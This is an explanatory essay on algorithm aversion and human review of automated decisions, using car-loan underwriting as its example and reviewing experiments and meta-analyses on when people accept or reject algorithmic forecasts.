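# Distrust of algorithms and legal rights to a human decision: do they slow automation?

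## Automated decisions, human review and two kinds of delay

Lenders, employers, hospitals, benefit offices and online platforms use software to decide, or to help a person decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment, a payment or an account. Many people prefer a human's judgment even when they know, or could find out, that an algorithm does at least as well. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Some laws also limit decisions made without a person; the best known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Distrust and law both keep people involved in decisions that software could make, but at different moments, as an application for a car loan shows.

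### One application, four arrangements

Suppose a customer at an American dealership wants to borrow $31,000 for a new car. *When Models Fail* (Khoei 2025) finds a similar average loan in data from lenders' monthly reports to the US securities regulator. The dealer forwards her application to several lenders. Each lender obtains her credit report and general credit score (the FICO score), often adds a score of its own, and compares the loan with the car's value and her debts with her income. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Who answers her depends on the lender.

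At some lenders, a credit analyst decides alone, reading the file and approving it, refusing it, or approving it on conditions such as a larger down payment or a co-signer. The analyst can call the dealer about an income that looks too high for the job, or discount an old bankruptcy that still lowers the score of someone whose finances have recovered. Fifth Third Bank was the only lender in Khoei's sample that used only this method.

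At other lenders, software recommends an answer and an analyst decides whether to follow it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Under prior review, the analyst must examine the case before any answer takes effect. The value of this review depends on whether the analyst has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. An analyst who has none of these and approves whatever the software recommends performs only nominal review. In practice the software then makes the decision, even if the lender's written procedures assign it to the analyst.

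Alternatively, the system decides and a person reviews the decision only on request. A customer who is refused credit finds out within seconds, and the refusal takes effect at once. If she doesn't know that she can ask for a review, or another lender has already accepted her, no analyst ever reads her file.

Finally, the system may decide alone, with no analyst to appeal to. Upstart, an American marketplace that connects borrowers to more than 100 banks and credit unions, comes close to this for the loans it arranges. In the third quarter of 2025, 91 percent of its loans went through with no human intervention by Upstart, according to company figures reported by PYMNTS in *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. The figure covers only loans that were made, so it doesn't show how many refused applicants reached a person.

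Most lenders that employ analysts use several of these arrangements at once. In the process Khoei describes, software approves the clean files, rejects the plainly risky ones and sends the rest to an analyst, along with any file whose data don't match. The analyst does not see everything behind the software's output and judges the case afresh, so this review is closer to a person deciding alone than to a person deciding with a recommendation. Lenders therefore usually automate decisions on only a share of their applications. That share varies even among the financing arms of car makers, which serve similar customers. Nissan's underwrote more than half of its loans by hand, while General Motors' relied far more on software.

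### Why refusing an algorithm can cost accuracy

Evidence that formulas often predict better than people predates decision-making software. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. For each man, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and the nature of the crime, were favourable. Grove and Meehl (1996) compare this count with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The psychiatrists were slightly more accurate about who would succeed on parole and much less accurate about who would fail. They also left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided, while the count covered every man.

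Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical prediction" to mean a person weighing the facts, and "statistical prediction" to mean a fixed rule that turns the facts into a forecast. The rule did at least as well as the person in every comparison, by Grove and Meehl's later count. In one comparison, from 1943, college counsellors forecast first-year students' grades after interviewing each student and reading test scores, personality inventories and an eight-page form. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

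The book annoyed clinicians and set off decades of further tests. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10 percent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had already tallied the studies, counting one for either side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly a hit rate of 60 percent against 50. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinician won in 8, and the other 64 showed no real difference. Years of training and experience made little difference, and the clinicians' results look worse given that in most of the studies they had all the information in the formula and more.

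Both results are now history. The rules in those studies were mostly regression equations, tables and simple tallies, and the 10 percent is an average over parole, psychiatric diagnosis, business failure and much else, so nobody should carry it over to a particular lending model of today. The reason behind the result has aged better. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, derives it from the way the contest keeps score. Take all applicants whose files are identical in every recorded respect, and let $q$ be the share of them who default. A forecaster who gives each of them a default probability $p$, and who pays the squared error as a penalty, has an average penalty of

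$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The best forecast is the group's own default rate. If 8 percent default, a forecast of 8 percent costs 0.0736 per applicant on average and a forecast of 20 percent costs 0.088. An analyst who moves individual applicants up and down on a hunch adds error, unless the hunch tracks something real that the file leaves out. Once everyone agrees to judge forecasts by their average, Recht argues, a statistical rule wins almost by definition.

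This also shows the limits of the result. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Someone who knows about the leg will predict better than the table. Recht adds that Meehl's problems have only a few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that the future must resemble the past. It often does not, so technology companies constantly retrain their models. Medical risk scores, however, may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years.

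*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a good test of automated lending, an experiment in which a large American car lender randomly assigned each application to software or to its human underwriters. The software's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. In a 2021 presentation of the experiment, Jansen and colleagues reported a default gap of 1.6 percentage points and a sample of about 2 million applications, which led to some 140,000 loans. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software did better on complicated ones.

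The human underwriters seem to have done worse partly because of their incentives. They competed with other lenders for loans, and they favoured risky borrowers whose loans fell just under 125 percent of the car's value, the limit above which the lender required special approval and a higher rate. The software also set interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher. The lender was better off with the software, but it is harder to say whether borrowers were, since a borrower may gain from avoiding a loan she would have failed to repay and lose from paying more for one she repays.

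### Adoption delay and decision delay

Adoption delay is the time between when a system becomes good enough for a task and when it is first used for that task. Decision delay is the time that a requirement for human involvement adds to each decision once the system is in use. A lender, for example, can face one kind of delay without the other.

Distrust mainly delays adoption. If the head of credit at the customer's lender doesn't believe in the scoring software, the lender doesn't install it, or uses it only for a few easy files, and analysts keep deciding as before. The customer notices nothing, because nobody has added a step to her application. Grove and Meehl complained in 1996 that most professionals still relied on their own judgment after 66 years of consistent findings against it. This delay can be expensive. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology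 on Consumer Lending*, studied a large car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring and estimated that it raised profit by roughly $1,000 per loan. A similar lender making 10,000 loans a year would forgo about $10 million for every year it waited.

A legal requirement for human review affects lenders that already have the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file waits 24 hours for an analyst, who then needs half an hour to review it. Reviewing every file before a decision adds 24.5 hours to every application, including those the software would have approved in seconds. Review on request adds nothing for customers who don't ask. If 5 percent ask, the average delay across all applicants is a little over an hour, but those 5 percent each wait the full 24.5 hours, and the refusal stands while they wait. Most of the delay in this example is time spent waiting for an analyst,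 so it depends on how many analysts the lender employs. Khoei found that lenders that used both software and human underwriters shifted loans to human review only modestly during the COVID-19 pandemic; their underwriters could not take on many more files, and hiring was slow.

Distrust and legal review requirements can each cause either kind of delay. A lender that distrusts its new software may have analysts recheck every file, which delays decisions even though no law requires it. A legal review requirement can also delay adoption if the reviewers' wages cancel out what the software would save.

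Not every slow adopter distrusts algorithms. Adoption delay starts only when the system is good enough, and it can be hard to tell when that is. Khoei compared loans just above and just below the credit scores at which the financing arms of Nissan and Volkswagen became much more likely to let software decide. Before the pandemic, loans decided by software and by analysts had similar default rates. After it began, the software's loans defaulted more often. Analysts had cut loan sizes and shortened terms, while models trained on calmer years could not detect that whole industries were about to lay people off. In a separate comparison, the damage at fully automated lenders fell mostly on borrowers with lower incomes and lower credit scores. Jansen and colleagues had found that in normal times the software's advantage was greatest among risky borrowers, so a lender that kept its analysts in 2019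 was giving up profit on the same kind of customer for whom it would need them a year later. Some lenders say they keep analysts for such emergencies, and that should not be counted as algorithm aversion.

### What delay is good for

Delay gives people time to find out that a system does harm, and lending shows why they may need that time. In Khoei's full sample, 1.2 percent of loans defaulted within one year and 4.7 percent within three. After one year, a lender has seen only about a quarter of the three-year defaults, so a bad model can keep approving loans for a long time before its record looks bad.

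Some harms can be detected only across many decisions. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lending platform and found that its model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. An analyst reviewing one woman's application would have had little chance of seeing this, since her score would look like anybody else's. Detecting the errors required thousands of loans and their outcomes. The errors went away when the model included race and gender, but lenders leave these out to comply with fair-lending law.

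The two delays protect against different mistakes. Waiting a day for an analyst's review can catch a mismatched Social Security number or an out-of-date bankruptcy, but it is a poor way to catch a model that is slightly wrong about half the population. A year of trial before full adoption can catch that, but only if someone compares the model's forecasts with outcomes during the year.

But delay also postpones benefits. Einav and colleagues found that about half the gains from credit scoring came from turning away high-risk borrowers and about half from offering more generous loans to low-risk ones. While a lender hesitates to adopt it, some low-risk borrowers get smaller loans than they could have had, and some people take on loans they will fail to repay. Under prior review, a customer whom the software would have approved on Saturday may wait until Monday for her car. Whether these losses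 outweigh the harm that delay prevents depends on how good the system is, which people are often still trying to find out.

The answer also depends on how long the delays last, and it is unclear whether distrust and legal review will keep slowing automation or only postpone it for a while. Distrust might fade as people get used to the software. Reviewers under a legal duty might start to approve the software's decisions without checking them, and a lender that answers in seconds might take customers from one that answers in a day. There is no sign in the car-loan market that any of this must happen quickly. In Khoei's data, the share of loans decided by software hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, even during the pandemic. Upstart's 91 percent shows how far a lending business can go when it starts from software.

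## What experiments on algorithm aversion measure

Preferring a human's judgment counts as algorithm aversion only if the algorithm performs at least as well and the person knows this or could find it out. Refusing an algorithm that performs worse than the human is sensible, and if nobody has compared the two, a person who refuses the algorithm is not ignoring any evidence.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), where it means choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably better, while others use it whenever people disapprove of an algorithm that might be better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe "softer"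 forms, in which people prefer a human in the abstract, without clear evidence about who performs better. A survey in which most people say they would rather see a human doctor shows only this softer form.

### Refusals that are not algorithm aversion

An analyst who overrides software that has missed defaults all year is right to distrust it. To rule out this kind of justified distrust, an experimenter has to know how accurate the person and the algorithm are, and give participants a fair chance to learn this.

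A preference for one's own judgment is harder to rule out. People often give too little weight to advice from anyone, and this is easily mistaken for algorithm aversion, as a study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) shows. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on a source that missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. When the source was a statistical model, 46 percent accepted it, compared with only 21 percent when it was another person with the same average error.

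Other people dislike automation because of what it does to jobs. An analyst may oppose software because it would replace her, even if she believes it predicts better than she does. Experimenters can largely remove this motive by paying participants for accurate forecasts, since a participant with no job at stake loses money by betting on the worse forecaster. In the 2015 experiments, participants were more willing to bet on a model over another participant's forecasts than over their own, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that aversion may be stronger in people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. A preference for one's own judgment would explain the difference just as well.

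### What people did after seeing a model err

In the first of the 2015 studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They used application data such as test scores, interview quality and work experience to predict how real MBA students ranked among their classmates on a mix of grades, respect from fellow students, employer prestige and later job success. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same application data.

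The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose once whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts for the next ten students or on the model's. Each forecast within five percentile points of the truth earned $1.

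The model's forecasts of MBA performance had a correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes, against 0.16 for people's forecasts. In this study, betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it. Across the paper's five studies, most people bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, but on the human if they had. Those who saw both forecasters perform were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83 percent of them had just seen it do better than the human.

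The result held when the alternative to the model was an earlier participant's judgment, so a preference for one's own judgment can't fully explain it. It also held in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, who ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. In this task, people's error was nearly twice the model's.

The size of the effect varied considerably, however. The reported test statistics can be converted into a correlation between watching both forecasters, as opposed to never seeing the model, and then betting on the human. This correlation is about 0.38 in the first study, 0.23 when the alternative was another person, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. The effect may be smaller in the airline studies because people forgive a model more readily when it is far more accurate than the human. But those studies also used different participants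 and payments, and a single paid forecast instead of ten, so we can't tell from them whether this explanation is right.

In the smaller airline study, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model perform better ($p = 0.11$). The researchers ran a larger, direct replication because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In the replication, the effect was significant even among people who had seen the model perform better ($p = 0.002$).

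Confidence ratings help explain the choices. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own errors. The second difference was not statistically significant, even though people's own errors were larger than the model's. The same pattern appeared in both airline studies. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites work from 2007 and 2021 that is consistent with this conclusion.

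People seem to forgive these errors partly because the errors are their own. When the human forecaster was someone else, seeing that person's errors lowered confidence in them significantly, from 3.11 to 2.79. Confidence in the model fell slightly more, from 3.30 to 2.86.

Some loss of confidence was also justified. In the larger airline study, people in the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, and people got about 2. Anyone who learns this should trust both forecasters less, but it was a mistake to then bet on the less accurate human forecasts.

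Experiments on algorithm aversion measure the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other writers have wrongly cited them as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. In other experiments, people give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

### Why a riskier forecaster can seem better

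Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, explain algorithm aversion mainly by how people respond to error, rather than by anything specific to machines. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12.

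Someone with this attitude may prefer an erratic forecaster to a steady one. Suppose that a miss of size $e$ feels as bad as $\sqrt{e}$, an invented rule with the right shape. A steady algorithm misses by 4 every time. A person is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 the other half, so her average error is 4.5. The felt costs are

$$\sqrt{4} = 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{9} = 1.5.$$

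The person seems like the better forecaster, although she is worse on average. Under the squared penalty Recht used in his argument for statistical rules, where lower scores are better, the algorithm would score 16 and the person 40.5.

When outcomes are uncertain, even the best algorithm is rarely exactly right. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes an experiment that varied how predictable a task was and let participants choose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the task became less predictable, more people chose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. In another experiment, participants choosing between two models paid more for the one with the better chance of a perfect forecast, although both offered the same average performance and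 expected earnings. Neither option was a human forecaster, so a preference for humans cannot explain this result.

The 2015 data fit this explanation only in part. In the larger airline study, every group thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right, so the hope of a perfect forecast cannot be the only reason people abandoned it. The first study used the MBA task, which was much less predictable, and its results are what Dietvorst and Bharti would expect. People who had watched only the model guessed that it came within five points 28 percent of the time and that they themselves would do so 33 percent of the time.

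If they are right, whether a choice counts as algorithm aversion can depend on how one measures performance. A lender with 10,000 loans cares about total losses, and a few excellent decisions don't make up for many bad ones. Someone who can use only a nearly exact answer might reasonably choose the erratic forecaster. Participants in the first 2015 study did not have this reason to reject the model, because they would have earned more by using it even though the bonus rewarded only close forecasts.

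People may also compare the algorithm with a performance goal instead of with the human. In a study that Chicago Booth describes, participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their goal stayed with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better than people. Dietvorst interprets this as people treating human judgment as the default and asking only whether the algorithm is good enough.

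### Letting people change the forecast

People accept an imperfect model much more readily if they can change its forecasts. In the main experiments of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Some had to choose between using its forecasts unchanged and not using them at all. Others also chose whether to use the model, but if they did, they could adjust each forecast slightly or overrule half of them.

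Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested the same idea on a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Their model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Both teams paid participants for accuracy, and both found that letting them adjust the model's predictions raised acceptance by more than 20 percentage points.

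| Task | Changes allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test, laboratory | None | 32% |
| Mathematics test, laboratory | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Mathematics test, laboratory | Up to 10 points on each forecast | 76% |
| Mathematics test, online | None | 47% |
| Mathematics test, online | Up to 10 points on each forecast | 71% |
| Mathematics test, online | Up to 5 points on each forecast | 71% |
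| Mathematics test, online | Up to 2 points on each forecast | 68% |
| Bicycle rentals, online | None | 51% |
| Bicycle rentals, online | Up to 50 bicycles on each forecast | 74% |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to two points worked about as well as letting them adjust by up to ten, and those limited to two points moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. Participants seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about correcting the model.

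In a further experiment, the same researchers had people complete ten forecasts and then told them how large their errors had been. More than 80 percent still chose to use the model in some way for the next ten. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30 percent chose to use them unchanged in the second, compared with 12 percent of those who had not been allowed to adjust them. Adjusting the forecasts did not make them more accurate than the model's. In the second round, people who could move each forecast by up to ten points missed by an average of 17.9 points, about the same as people who used the model alone (18.2). People who could adjust without limit missed by 20.3 points, and people who forecast without the model missed by 24.5. However, people had chosen their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

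Letting people adjust a recommendation seems to ease a general reluctance to hand over a decision, rather than aversion to algorithms specifically. In the study that compared a model with another person, the chance to adjust by up to five points raised acceptance of the model from 46 to 69 percent and of the person from 21 to 41 percent. This may be good enough for employers. But an analyst who can move a credit score by only two points has little power to change an outcome, so a lender that wins over its staff this way may be left with human review in name only.

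Explaining the model had less effect. Bohlen and colleagues showed half of their 280 participants charts of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's prediction. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 64 percent of those who saw the charts accepted it, compared with 60 percent of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average errors were slightly lower with the charts, but the researchers estimated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect so small an effect reliably. Participants saw the charts once, before they knew they would have to choose, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. The result provides little evidence about the effect of explaining a single decision, such as why a lender refused a particular applicant.

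*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people meet the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.23 gives the average person who received the treatment a more favorable attitude toward the algorithm than about 59 percent of those who did not, and an effect of 0.55 raises that to about 71 percent. The paper suggests further testing of inexpensive measures, such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful or describing the task in more objective terms, neither of which tells people how accurate the algorithm is.

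### Choice, weight of advice and stated trust

Most of these experiments measure a choice with money at stake. This shows what people will do when a mistake costs them money, but such a choice can make a slight preference look like a complete rejection. In the laboratory study of test scores, 68 percent of people given an all-or-nothing choice refused the model. The researchers randomly assigned another group to see the model's forecasts and use them as much as they liked. This group's answers ended up 8.2 points from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 points for people who forecast without seeing it. The smaller distance suggests that people would rely heavily on a model that most of them would refuse in an all-or-nothing choice, but seeing its answer before forming their own may have pulled them towards it.

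Weight of advice is a finer measure. The participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

If an analyst puts an applicant's risk of default at 10 percent, learns that the software's estimate is 20, and settles on 14, she has moved 4 points out of a possible 10, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.4. This alone doesn't show aversion to algorithms. A researcher has to give other analysts the same advice under a colleague's name, and if they also give it a weight of 0.4, the analysts are just attached to their own estimates. The weight can't be calculated when the first estimate already matches the advice, because that means dividing by zero. It also doesn't show whether an analyst was right to hold back. She should move halfway if her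 estimate and the advice are equally accurate and their errors are independent, and nearly all the way if the advice is much better.

Departing from advice can even be a sign of using it well. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of these had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues therefore judged participants by their errors, because judging them by their distance from the model's predictions would have counted useful corrections as aversion.

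For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often count how many final decisions match the recommendation and call this compliance. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) use compliance as a proxy for trust, but a person who would have reached the same answer alone also counts as complying. They therefore looked separately at cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong. Someone who follows the system equally often in both trusts it too much, even if her overall compliance seems reasonable.

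Stated trust is the easiest measure to collect, since a researcher can ask patients or customers about systems they have never used, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. In the 2015 experiments, most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human still bet on the human. They gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their choices.

A head of credit who decides whether to buy scoring software makes something like the all-or-nothing choice, so refusals in experiments that offer that choice are relevant to delays in adoption by lenders. An analyst who already has a recommendation on her screen is closer to the people in a weight-of-advice study, and she may say that she distrusts the software but follow it anyway.

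### A patient unlike those in the tests

Suppose that in a test, a system for reading scans correctly diagnoses 90 percent of patients and doctors correctly diagnose 85 percent. A woman with an uncommon inherited condition learns that the test included nobody who has it. She asks for a doctor to read her scan instead.

She can't decide between the system and the doctors from the averages alone. Suppose that 2 percent of all patients had her condition and that the system was right for only 60 percent of them. Its overall accuracy would then be 89.4 percent, still well above the doctors'. Her worry is reasonable, given that the lending model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. She can't know whether the system is at least as accurate as the doctors for people like her until somebody tests it on them, so her refusal is not algorithm aversion.

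One can object that nobody has tested the doctors on such patients either. If a patient's doctor has never seen her condition, she is choosing between two unknowns, and a settled preference for the human would be one of Sunstein and Gaffe's softer forms of algorithm aversion. But the doctor may be able to look up the condition or notice something that the system cannot take as input.

Every patient differs in some way from those the system was tested on, so if any difference justified a refusal, no refusal would count as algorithm aversion. A difference justifies refusal only if it could plausibly affect the system's accuracy. For example, an inherited condition that changes how tissue looks on a scan qualifies, but left-handedness probably doesn't.

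Suppose the hospital then tests the system on several hundred people with her condition, and it is again more accurate than the doctors. If she understands this and still refuses because she thinks a doctor will be more accurate, she does show algorithm aversion. She might instead refuse because she wants a doctor who can explain the diagnosis and take responsibility for it, which better accuracy figures would not give her.

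Evidence about similar people seems to help participants judge when to trust a model. Behzad and colleagues asked 272 participants to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000, most of them with help from a model that was right 80 percent of the time. One group saw that overall figure together with the model's accuracy for similar individuals, and another saw the model's confidence in each prediction. Both groups became better at telling when to trust the model. The method behind the figures for similar individuals identified the model's mistakes with only 66 percent accuracy.

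A hospital could also persuade the patient without testing anything. One known remedy for algorithm aversion, listed by Bohlen and colleagues, is to present the algorithm as one that considers individual characteristics. The woman might then accept the system without learning any more about how well it reads the scans of people with her condition. An experiment that counted only acceptances would record her change of mind as a reduction in algorithm aversion.

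## When people prefer the algorithm

People who have never seen an algorithm make a mistake often trust it more than they trust another person. Even in the experiments that made algorithm aversion famous, most participants who had not watched the model perform were willing to bet on it. Logg and colleagues gave people the same advice, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a person. People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect the researchers call algorithm appreciation.

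### The same advice under two labels

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the person's actual weight, and could revise their guess. Some participants read that the estimate was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. Everyone saw the same number, so only the label could explain a difference in how the two groups used it.

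Logg and colleagues measured that difference with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

The researchers then tried tasks that seem much less suited to calculation. In one, participants forecast where ten songs would rank on the Billboard chart. In another, they read about a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find this person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. In each task, participants gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

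| Task | Participants | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight from a photograph, online | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart position of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Body weight from a photograph, university | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

These gaps are fairly large. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 results and found that people moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. Calling the adviser an algorithm made nearly as much difference.

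Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 academic researchers and offered them a chance at a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's. Participants had actually given the algorithm's advice more weight, by almost as large a margin. In the photograph experiment, older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did, but people who were more comfortable with numbers relied on it more.

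People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. One stranger's guess is likely to be about as good as one's own, so it deserves a weight of about 0.5, which means moving halfway towards it. Logg and colleagues argue that participants should have adopted the 314-person figure outright. Participants actually gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the weight it deserved. If people's guesses err independently and in no common direction, someone who moves 34 percent of the way towards an average of 314 guesses cuts her typical error by about a third, while adopting the average would cut it by 94 percent.

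### Rivals and experts

People choose the algorithm less often when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues reused the airline-passenger task from the 2015 experiments, without showing anyone how the model had performed, and let 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. In one group, 88 percent chose the model's estimate over another participant's, while in the other, 66 percent chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore overconfidence, though most people here still chose the model over themselves.

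Professional forecasters were harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in American national security, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 people from an online panel. Everyone guessed how much the person in the photograph weighed and estimated the probability of three events in business and world politics, such as Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30 percent that is typical in research on advice.

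The professionals discounted advice from humans as well as from the algorithm, so their behavior isn't algorithm aversion. A manager who saw only that they ignored the software would probably mistake it for that.

Logg and colleagues also report that the professionals forecast less accurately because they resisted the advice. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice from people, but the online participants did better with advice from the algorithm. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on weights because it comes from only three questions. The researchers scored them by squared error on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The advice scored 0.08 on whether the carmaker Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and 0.42 on the Britain question. It scored 1.55 on whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end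 of 2016, because it put the chance at 12 percent and the event occurred two days before the deadline. Someone who followed the advice exactly would have averaged 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering "50 percent" to all three questions, so these questions are a poor test of whether experts should listen to the algorithm.

### Taste, uniqueness and morals

Much of the evidence of aversion comes from other kinds of decisions. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) cites similar evidence that shoppers welcome an algorithm's recommendations for practical products but resist them for products they buy for pleasure.

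Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, since Logg's participants preferred the algorithm's assessment of a stranger's love life. Who the decision affects may matter more. Castelo and colleagues have suggested that Logg's participants preferred the algorithm because they were judging for other people, whereas other experiments asked people about decisions for themselves.

When a decision is about them, people worry that a machine will overlook what is unique about them, a concern that doesn't arise when they guess a stranger's weight. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, traced patients' reluctance to this belief. The patient with an uncommon inherited condition had a specific reason to hold it, because nobody had tested the system on people like her. Most people who feel that their case is unusual have no such reason, but they may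 still expect software to treat them as an average, even if it considers more facts about them than a hurried doctor would.

Moral stakes are a separate obstacle. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found this aversion in decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Participants thought that machines could neither fully think nor feel, and a better track record doesn't obviously answer that objection.

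Experiments also differ in which human they compare with the algorithm. In Logg's photograph experiment, the human advisers were ordinary study participants, while a patient who refuses a diagnostic system expects to see a doctor. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that researchers' descriptions of the human and the algorithm change how competent each seems, and that this explains some of the contradictory findings. It also cites an argument that appreciation declines as people see more of the adviser's predictive performance, which fits how people responded to the model in the 2015 experiments.

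### Capability and personalization

Qin and colleagues tried to reconcile the findings in a 2025 meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which covered 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants in total. Each study compared people's preferences for AI and for humans in one or more of 93 contexts. "AI" here includes everything from simple statistical advice to restaurant robots.

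The researchers propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at a task and whether the task requires personalization, meaning attention to the individual. In MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, connects capability with the practical need to get a job done and personalization with the psychological need to be recognised as unique. The researchers expect people to prefer AI only if it seems more capable and personalization seems unnecessary. Predicting share prices would meet both conditions. Many patients think diagnosing skin cancer requires personalization, even if they accept that the system is more accurate.

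To test this, a group of coders rated each context for AI's capability and the need for personalization, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers then sorted the studies by these ratings. Where AI seemed more capable and personalization unnecessary, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In all other contexts, they preferred humans by 0.50. If attitudes followed a bell curve, a random person's reaction to the AI would be more favourable than another's reaction to the human about 58 percent of the time in the first group of contexts. In the rest, the reaction to the human would be more favourable about 64 percent of the time.

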